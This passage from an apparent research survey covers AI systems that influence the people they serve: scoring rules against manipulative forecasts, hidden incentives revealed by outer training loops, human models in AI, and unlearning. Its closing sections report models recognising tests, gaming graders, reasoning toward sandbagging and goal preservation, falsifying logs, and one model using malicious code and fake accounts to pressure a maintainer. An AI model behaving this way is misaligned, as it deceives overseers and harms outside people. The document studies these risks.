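Suppose the better treatment works 50% of the time. One model forecasts 20%, its rival forecasts 50%, and the hospital believes the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, so it picks the better one. The first model then has an expected squared error of 0.34 and its rival 0.25, so the first loses 0.09 points to its rival. If both forecasts are false, either model can gain by switching to the true probability. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action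 are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and models alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition achieves this.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training the models on the effect their forecasts had on decisions. The models' accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving with competition, but without it, accuracy fell after an initial improvement and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competition between two differing predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, faster than training it where forecasts had no effect.

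The proofs assume that every model knows the true probabilities. The simulation relaxed this assumption slightly, but Hudson leaves a general theory for models with different information to future work. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes can also remain somewhat inaccurate. The list of actions has to be detailed enough, because if a professor asks only which restaurant to choose, a model can still influence what they order by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a very long list with few comparisons, but someone still has to write a list that covers how people might react.

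### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a model that only predicts is Scientist AI, from a group led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as an alternative to AI agents, and suggested either fixing the training objective independently of real-world interactions or restricting the system to counterfactual questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version.

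Its core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Most of the data record who said what, not whether it is true. If someone writes that a product is safe, the Predictor takes as given only that they wrote it, and estimates separately whether it is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope this kind of inference will keep the Predictor from imitating people's goals or telling users what they want to hear.

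Their main safeguard is "consequence-invariant" training. Nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions of the Predictor may depend on what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor does learn to predict those consequences. It can answer the question "If we announce $q$, how likely is the event?", and a separate program called the scaffold looks for an announcement that satisfies

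$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } q)).$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate for the event $y$ given the context $x$, and "do" means that the announcement is treated as an intervention, so it may change the future but is not evidence about the past. If several fixed points exist, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none exist, it can pick the announcement that comes closest to being one. The scaffold can also withhold an answer when the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

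For the bank, the Predictor would supply the whole curve $f$, and the scaffold would find the accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. A well-designed scaffold would announce 10%, but it would be choosing that forecast by its effect on people, which is optimization with a response model. The proposal still uses the human model this way, but in a program that people can inspect. Its safety then depends on who writes the criteria and whether they leave anything out.

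The observed consequences of predictions can still become ordinary data in a later training run, so successive Predictors may drift toward a fixed point even if none of them optimizes for one.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training has favored any of them, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small. The argument that $R$ is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, since few Predictors would make them all by chance, so it doesn't cover a bank run that follows from one forecast. The argument that $C$ is small rests on consequence-invariance, which removes the direct reward for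 causing harm but leaves accidental correlations.

The proposal is a set of requirements, not yet a working system. It has no finished algorithm for labeling the data, and it calls for training from scratch rather than from an existing language model. The guarantees cover neither misuse of an honest Predictor nor agents that others build around it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several and recommends adding independent checks and operational controls.

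### Centaur, and searching a predictor for influence

Researchers have already built broad models that predict human behavior. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one called Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Training rewarded Centaur only for predicting responses that participants had already given, so influencing people could not increase its reward.

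Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices made by people left out of its training data, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. It beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted behavior in tasks unlike those it was trained on, including logical reasoning problems.

Someone who wants to influence people can use an accurate predictor of their behavior, even if the predictor has no incentives of its own. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find the experimental designs that produce the largest effects. A seller could search the same way for the wording or timing that best gets people to buy something. Researchers have used smaller models of human choice to train adversaries that shaped people's decisions in several laboratory tasks. Other researchers learned how people combine an AI's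 recommendations with its explanations, then altered the explanations to push people toward particular decisions, often without the participants noticing anything wrong.

How well such a search works depends on whether the predictor's errors mislead it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur predicts the next choice well but diverges from people when it has to continue from its own simulated choices. In one task, where the better of two options changes halfway through, people switch after a few trials, but some runs of Centaur never did. In another, Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had also simulated that task and reported similar overall scores and a similar level of exploration for Centaur and people, so the two papers may disagree partly because they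 compare different statistics. These errors could add up in the long simulations needed to plan how to influence someone over many steps, but a search for a single persuasive message would not rely on such simulations.

An imperfect model of people can still be accurate enough to help find good theories of their behavior. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran an automated search for theories of how people choose between two products, using only Centaur's simulated choices. On ten experiments with real people, the two resulting theories had average squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard theories. Theories found by running the same search on people instead of Centaur reached 0.018. Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur only has to be right about the differences between competing theories.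 They expect its errors to matter more when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments are far from its training data.

They were looking for explanations, not ways to influence people, but part of their argument applies to influence too. Someone comparing two sales pitches needs the model only to rank them correctly, not to predict exactly how many people will buy. Newer models may make this work in more situations. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) reports that data from models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human behavior, although it calls for continual checks against new human data. *OdysSim* (2026) describes models that play customers in retail and airline conversations with an AI agent, and reports gains in how closely they resemble real customers. A developer could train a sales agent against such customers, much as Williams and colleagues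 trained their chatbots.

None of the scoring rules above would prevent this, because the predictor is already honest and its user is the one with the incentive. The search also takes little compute. Jagadish and colleagues ran theirs with the publicly released version of Centaur on a single GPU in about 24 hours.

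## How training can bring back an incentive that was left out

Centaur learned only from choices people had already made, but a system that keeps learning while people use it affects the data it learns from later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this effect auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its readers like, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by getting a driver to brake in time.

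### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Shortening a system's planning horizon does not stop influence from paying off. If a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he still clicks more afterward, and the company can still count those clicks. Myopic training only withholds credit for them from the recommendation that converted him. Krueger and colleagues use three terms to describe such situations:

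- An incentive is present if a behavior would raise the system's score.
- It is revealed if the system would learn that behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way.

A hidden incentive is one that is present but not revealed. For example, a model would score higher on a test by memorizing the answers, but it doesn't learn to do so because developers keep those answers out of its training. Myopic training likewise hides the incentive to convert Bob without removing it from the environment. The incentive is revealed if another part of the development process favors recommenders for their later clicks.

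A causal influence diagram can show that an incentive may be present, but whether it is revealed depends on the learning algorithm. Experiments can also be inconclusive, because a system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive if it lacks capacity or enough training, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

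### A game against one's own previous move

In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did before, and receives one of four rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 0.5 more reward at the current step but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The agent in the test has $\gamma = 0$, so it should defect, and it passes if it does. Cooperating is the unwanted behavior here, and it represents any sacrifice of present reward to change what comes later, such as showing readers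 unpopular articles to polarize them.

The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. With a myopic policy gradient, agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. The myopic training is the inner loop, and this selection is the outer loop. With large populations and small $T$, agents often cooperated more than they defected, although the rewards and the inner loop's discount factor had not changed.

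A second test gave a similar result for prediction. A model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged 0, so its best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 at the next step. Doing so added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but made the next prediction easier. Models given ordinary training did not learn to do this, while models given population-based training often did.

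### Why selection favors cooperation

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that selection covers a longer period than the inner loop. If selection happens every ten steps, an agent's latest reward depends partly on what it did one step earlier, so agents that cooperated are more likely to survive. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximized total reward over the interval between selections. Agents then learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step.

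Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. The second explanation is that an agent's present policy correlates with its past action. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it tends to receive the higher reward that follows cooperation.

In an example adapted from the paper, five agents cooperate and each earn 0 until one of them switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 at first, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. The copy also earns 0.5 at its first step, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original now earns −0.5. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection soon replaces the defectors.

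Correlation between successive actions can cause the same failure in Q-learning without an outer loop. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, Q-learning would estimate an average reward of 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But suppose the agent cooperates 95% of the time in one half of training and 5% in the other. Each action then usually follows the same action, so the estimates are about −0.41 for defecting and −0.10 for cooperating. A similar correlation inflated the estimated value of tampering when Uesato and colleagues ran decoupled Q-learning without their correction.

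In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Over 30 runs, including these five, ten agents failed the test. The failures depended on an artificial start, in which the agent had a made-up memory of earning −0.5 by defecting and the game treated its previous move as cooperation. Without such a start, agents always learned to defect. Some failed agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps, so more training did not reliably correct the problem.

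### Selection among recommenders

Krueger and colleagues also added population-based training to the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used. The outer loop ranked the recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks. Selection made them accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased both changes only above 60% accuracy and reduced them at low accuracy.

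Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals. If so, a developer who tested a weak system could wrongly conclude that the incentive was hidden. But the shift could also partly cause the higher accuracy, because readers become easier to predict as their interests narrow. The simulation shows that selection can increase a shift but doesn't estimate how much real readers would change.

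Because the outer loop selects by score, a remedy also has to change that score. Farquhar and colleagues did this by ranking the recommenders by a path-specific score.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried a different remedy, which they call context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the reward of the next learner in that copy instead of its own, so selection is less likely to favor cooperation.

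In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of training without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten agents with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiments, no agent cooperated most of the time when context swapping was used.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the simulation had no clear effect on how much selection shifted readers. Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons. Each recommender eventually returns to the same copy, where it can benefit from changes it made earlier, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The copies also start with identical readers but diverge over time, so a recommender keeps being given readers unlike those it has just learned about.

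In the original experiment, context swapping at first reduced the drift in users' preferences because the constant swaps slowed learning. Later, the more varied data made the recommenders more accurate, as it often does, and preferences drifted further than they did without swapping.

### Outer loops in current practice

Few companies train populations of recommenders this way, but most development processes include some outer loop:

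- Hyperparameter search trains models with different settings and keeps the settings that worked best.
- A/B tests give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results.
- Checkpoint selection saves a model at several points in training and releases the version that users or raters prefer.
- Retraining on deployment data teaches the next model from people's interactions with the current one.

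These loops differ in how strongly they can select for influence. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training has unusual control over the learned parameters, because it copies them directly and selects many times during a run. Hyperparameter search usually affects the parameters only indirectly, while checkpoint selection chooses them directly but may happen only once per release. Published results for the systems below mostly concern engagement, ratings or task performance, so any link to hidden incentives is an inference from how the loops work.

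#### Releasing the version that users prefer

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reinforcement learning was myopic in that it optimized single replies to fixed conversation histories, but the outer loop covered a longer period. In seven-day A/B tests, Meta measured how regularly users engaged with the characters (breadth) and, among those who engaged, how much they did so (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

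The tests also influenced how Meta trained later versions. The developers switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after it raised breadth by 1.52% in an A/B test. In another test, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised depth by 10.6% compared with training on older prompts.

A week-long test can reward effects that single-reply training ignores. If a reply on Monday makes a user more attached to a character, the user's extra conversations on Friday count in favor of the version that wrote the reply. This is an inference from how Nie and colleagues define their measures. We can't tell from higher engagement whether users came back because the conversations were better or because earlier conversations had changed what they wanted.

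In one version, depth fell by 2.9%. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on user conversations had scored this version's replies above the previous version's. Under a reward model trained on internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. The developers concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65%. This limit helps prevent gains that exist only in the reward model's scores, but it would not prevent a real gain in engagement that came from changing the users themselves.

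The positive user data behind the release of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also came from an outer loop. OpenAI compares candidate models in small A/B tests using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It later planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If it did so in these comparisons, it would be selecting models over a longer period, and slow changes in users could also count in a model's favor.

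#### Searching for a better reward

At YouTube, AI agents now run much of the outer loop. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the process as two nested problems:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, \Phi), \qquad \Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi M(\theta^*(\Phi)).$$

The inner problem is to find the ranking model's parameters $\theta$ that minimize its training loss $\mathcal{L}$. The outer problem is to find the configuration $\Phi$, including the definition of the reward, that does best on the business metrics $M$, subject to limits such as training cost. One agent proposes changes and tests them on recorded data. Another chooses which changes to try on live users, and those results take days or weeks to arrive.

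The agents wrote a new reward function that accounts for whether a user is actively engaging with content on the site. Engineers had also tried for months to tune four settings of an existing reward, without success. The agents tuned them in two weeks using only results from live users, which raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.21%. The system can run about 100 experiments a week, compared with at most about ten by hand. Engineers still supply the initial idea and review the final results.

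This kind of search could undo a safer reward. Suppose a designer excludes clicks that come from changed preferences from the reward. If agents can edit the reward and the company judges their edits by long-term engagement, the search will tend to select versions that count those clicks again. Wang and colleagues did not test this. YouTube's ranking model was already trained to estimate long-term value, so this is not an example of a myopic system losing its myopia.

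Other companies are automating the same work. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several systems in which agents propose, build and evaluate changes to recommenders. One of them, *AgentX* (2026), learns from live A/B results, although each release must first pass safety limits and human review. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes automating offline experiments on a search-ranking model while leaving the objective, the final review and the live experiment to people. That lets people reject a model that improves its results by changing its users, provided they measure such changes.

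#### Retraining on what users keep

Retraining can create an outer loop that nobody designed. People share or reuse some of a model's answers, and developers later collect this text to train the next model. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that training only on the answers people keep is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. In simplified form, REINFORCE follows the average of

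$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If $r$ is 1 for answers that people keep and 0 for the rest, discarded answers contribute nothing, and the update points in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers. Answers from earlier models need an extra weight, but the reward is still whatever made people keep them.

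Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. A small language model attempted the tasks, a program kept the correct solutions, and the researchers trained the next generation of the model on them. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many tasks as at the start for two kinds of puzzle and five times as many for the third.

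In that experiment, a program checked every plan, so the hidden reward was correctness. When people choose which answers to keep, they may also keep ones that flatter them or confirm their beliefs. The next model would then learn to produce more of these answers, even if its developers never used ratings as a reward. Replies that make people return more often could also become more common in the training data, since frequent users generate more of the conversations available for retraining. Corrêa and colleagues did not test either effect, but they warn that such an implicit reward could work against a model's safety training.

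## Whether a capable system models people anyway

Because training can restore an incentive that a designer removed, it might be safer to build systems that know very little about people. They would have no model of human error to exploit, whatever their training rewarded. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked AI safety researchers to put more effort into this approach.

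Kumar and Garrabrant argue mainly that human models make a system's work harder to check. In their example, an AI system designs public transit for a new city, and people review the design before anyone builds it. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned what reviewers like, and they still approve 90% of the good designs but now 80% of the bad ones, only 53% of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose score is then weaker evidence of what the student knows.

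Bugs could also do more damage in a system that models people. If a programming error reverses the sign of the objective, a system that solves puzzles will fail to solve them, but one meant to satisfy people will do what they like least. OpenAI once made this mistake while training GPT-2 on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with a good psychological model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. They also worry that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

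### Systems restricted to science and engineering

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a system without human models is hard to use well. Someone has to tell it what to do, and written objectives tend to leave out things people care about. The system also gets some information about people from the task itself. A transit problem involves riders, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who wrote them.

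One commenter argued that a system with enough information about what people want has a human model, whether or not anyone designed one, and that the most useful systems will have that much information. Each bit of it halves the set of behaviors a system might adopt, so 20 bits narrow the set to about a millionth of its original size.

The proposal is most plausible for science and engineering. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without needing to know anything about people. Garrabrant has argued that a very capable system might be much easier to make safe if it worked only on subjects like physics, because inspectors would only have to recognize whether it was reasoning about people at all. If the system had to model people, they would have to tell legitimate reasoning about people from plans to manipulate them, which he considers much harder.

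Rohin Shah agreed that developers should favor tasks in physics and engineering over sales and marketing. But he replied that doing without human models would also rule out much human oversight, because a system learns about its overseers from their feedback, especially feedback on how it reached a result. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add only 1% in a marketing system, which has to know about people anyway.

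This is a serious obstacle to combining the proposal with the other designs. Myopic approval and decoupled approval both train a system on judgments of individual actions, so they teach it what its overseers approve of. Shah also expected that teaching general reasoning from human examples would be much easier than having a system discover it alone. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested training in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video, but language models learn mainly from human text.

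### What the world-model theorems prove

A system's task may also require it to learn about people. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind for systems that keep performing well when their surroundings change.

Suppose a program sees a reader's clicks and has to guess whether she wanted each article. Someone then changes the situation, perhaps by making her tired, and tells the program about the change. If the program still makes the best possible guesses after every such change, someone could reconstruct from those guesses a causal model of everything that affects its score. In almost all cases, this includes how tiredness and interest combine to produce clicks. If the guesses are slightly worse, the reconstructed model has small errors and may omit weak causes.

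The theorem applies to inference about people more directly than to influence over them. It assumes that the program's decision doesn't affect anything else that matters for its score. A guess about what the reader wanted meets this condition, but a choice of which article to show her does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such choices, although they don't prove it.

A causal model learned for one objective is enough to find good decisions for any other objective that depends on the same variables, without new data. A system that has learned why a reader clicks, so that it can infer what she wants, may therefore need only a different objective to exploit her mistakes.

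#### Agents that act on their surroundings

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that act over many steps. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state in full.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
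- The agent can pursue goals that consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, where $n$ is at least 2. It achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability of success.

Let $P$ be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ whose error satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

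In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses which of two incompatible goals to pursue. For example, suppose an agent will show a reader gossip on 100 nights and can aim for either more than $k$ clicks or at most $k$. A competent agent aims for more than $k$ when $k$ is small and for at most $k$ when $k$ is large. If it switches at around 50, we can infer that she clicks about half the time. This inference doesn't require looking inside the agent or assuming that it plans.

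The impulsive reader clicks on unwanted items with a probability of 0.5 at night and 0.1 by day. If an agent can pursue goals with 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, then by the formula its choices must encode the night probability to within 0.075 and the day probability to within 0.045. These errors are too small for the agent to have missed the difference between night and day.

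An agent that is good at many long tasks that depend on how people respond must therefore encode how people respond in those tasks. It doesn't need to know how they respond in general, and an agent that only does chemistry needs only a model of chemistry. The theorem also doesn't cover a recommender that pursues a single goal, since the proof depends on how the agent chooses between goals.

Even a very competent agent can know little about rare reactions. Suppose one reader in 10,000 reacts to an article with a severe panic attack. For the agent described above, the error in its estimate of this probability could be as large as 0.0015, 15 times the probability itself. Such an agent could cause rare harm without any information about it.

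The agent may also lack some causal knowledge. If readers always become angrier and click more at the same moment, the agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues show that agents need this causal knowledge only if they have to adapt to changes in the environment, as in the earlier theorem.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but it doesn't show how the agent uses it. So the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will exploit people's mistakes, or even that it plans with a model of people.

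No agent can fully observe a person's state of mind, so the first assumption fails for people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that the agent can be less general than the original proof required, because long goals built from only two different sub-goals are enough.

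#### Myopic agents and extracted models

Richens and colleagues prove that myopic agents are an exception. An agent that only has to achieve goals immediately after its first action can act optimally without encoding any transition probabilities. This gives some support to short-horizon designs, but it shows only that such an agent doesn't need a model of how people respond. If a developer starts from a language model and trains it myopically, the model will already have learned about people from text.

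The theorem could also help designers who use path-specific objectives or penalties on preference shifts. Both methods need a response model, and the procedure in the theorem's proof could in principle extract one from a capable agent. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. A model of how people's preferences change would have far more than 20 states.

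### Removing what a language model knows about people

Language models learn about people before anyone trains them for a particular task. Before Binz and colleagues trained it on psychology experiments, the Llama model predicted participants' choices almost as well as specialized psychological models did. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to tell two kinds of user apart by small differences in the users' writing.

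Researchers can test for such knowledge by asking the model questions or by looking inside the network. Some questions test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In a typical one, a person leaves the room, someone else moves that person's keys, and the model has to say where the owner will look for them. A correct answer shows that the model can predict what a person with a false belief will do, though it might have learned the answer from similar stories.

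Evidence from inside a network can rule out some of these shortcuts. Richens and Everitt describe a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match. A similar test could show whether a chatbot represents a user's age or gullibility and whether its replies depend on that representation.

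A developer who doesn't want a model to have such knowledge can filter it out of the training data or try to remove it afterward. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing about 8% of the documents for containing at least two blocklisted terms. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the topic, with no apparent loss of other abilities. They were also highly resistant to relearning it, even after 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text.

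Removing knowledge from a finished model, often called unlearning, was less durable. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous topics no longer produce their usual internal activity. The protection quickly wore off when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. They report that earlier methods generally fail within several hundred steps of further training. They argue that training a finished model rarely changes its knowledge deeply, so a little more training can recover what was removed.

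#### Facts about viruses and knowledge of people

These results probably don't apply to knowledge of human psychology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. A model can learn how people respond to flattery, guilt or urgency from almost any novel, advertisement or online argument. No list of terms would isolate this knowledge, and removing every document that contains any of it would leave little to train on.

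Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than models trained on the unfiltered data. Manipulating people takes a tendency to do it as well as knowledge of how, and a model that had seen no examples of manipulation might also be worse at recognizing and avoiding it.

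Even a perfect filter wouldn't keep a model from learning about people while it is in use. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. In a conversation, the user's messages similarly provide information about the user. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using such passages, but a chatbot that couldn't use what its user had just written would be of little use.

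Teaching a model false psychology may not work either. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents with false information about biological threats, and this worked no better than filtering alone. Training the filtered models further on these documents often raised their scores on the topic.

A narrower filter could still be worthwhile. A developer might remove manipulation manuals or detailed records of successful scams, which are closer to the rare, precise documents that filtering handles well. A capable model could probably work out some of the same techniques from ordinary text, but it would have to do so without instructions.

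### Knowledge, use and reward

If a system does model people, three questions remain: whether it has the knowledge in question, whether it uses that knowledge to choose its actions, and whether training rewarded it for doing so. These need separate answers because a system can have knowledge it never uses, or use knowledge in ways that training never rewarded. Much of the recent evidence concerns models' knowledge of the people who test and train them.

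#### Is the knowledge there?

Current models have learned that developers test and train them, and they sometimes reason about this without prompting. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that the model occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape later models. For example, it reasons that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. This happened in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

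GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve goals its developers would want to remove. The model could behave well in training so that training didn't change those goals, then pursue them after release.

Højmark and Newman found this by reading what the model wrote, and such evidence may become harder to get. Monitors typically rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it plans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release, and its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says these tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

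#### Is it used in choosing actions?

Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of being tested affected the model's choices. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it. The judge connected an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Measuring that effect would require comparing the model's choices with and without the awareness.

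An incident in July 2026 involved knowledge of ordinary people rather than testers. UK AISI had asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

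Fake accounts are useful only if the maintainer is likely to give in to what looks like pressure from several people. The model therefore appears to have used knowledge of how people respond to social pressure, although its task was to break into a computer network, not to persuade anyone.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the same behavior in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So a model can correctly answer that an action would cause harm and still take it, which makes questioning a model about people a poor way to predict how it will treat them.

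#### Did training reward the use?

Researchers have to follow a model through training to find out whether it learns to model people anyway. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) does this for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. "Metagaming" means reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention it. During one stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the share of alignment tests that the model identified in writing as alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stretch came before any safety training, and its tasks included no alignment tests.

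Metagaming in general increased on both alignment and capability tests. It rose even in tests where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

In one pair of tests, the researchers told the model either that a high score would block its release or that a low score would. During training, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only when a high score would block release, which might give it a reason to do badly on purpose. This suggests that the model reasons about evaluation when the consequences of its score make that relevant, rather than just repeating a learned phrase.

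OpenAI thinks that metagaming may help models earn reward in many kinds of task, and that intensive training would therefore tend to select for it. Højmark and Newman similarly guess that GLM-5.3's reasoning about future models grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking. The increase in metagaming in o3 is good evidence that training encouraged it, but it could be a side effect of something else that earned reward. A stronger test would compare two training runs that differ only in whether reasoning about the grader gives the model an advantage.

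More metagaming did not always mean worse behavior. In a test where o3 could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell during training but ended near where it began. In another test, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% after the later stages of training, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.
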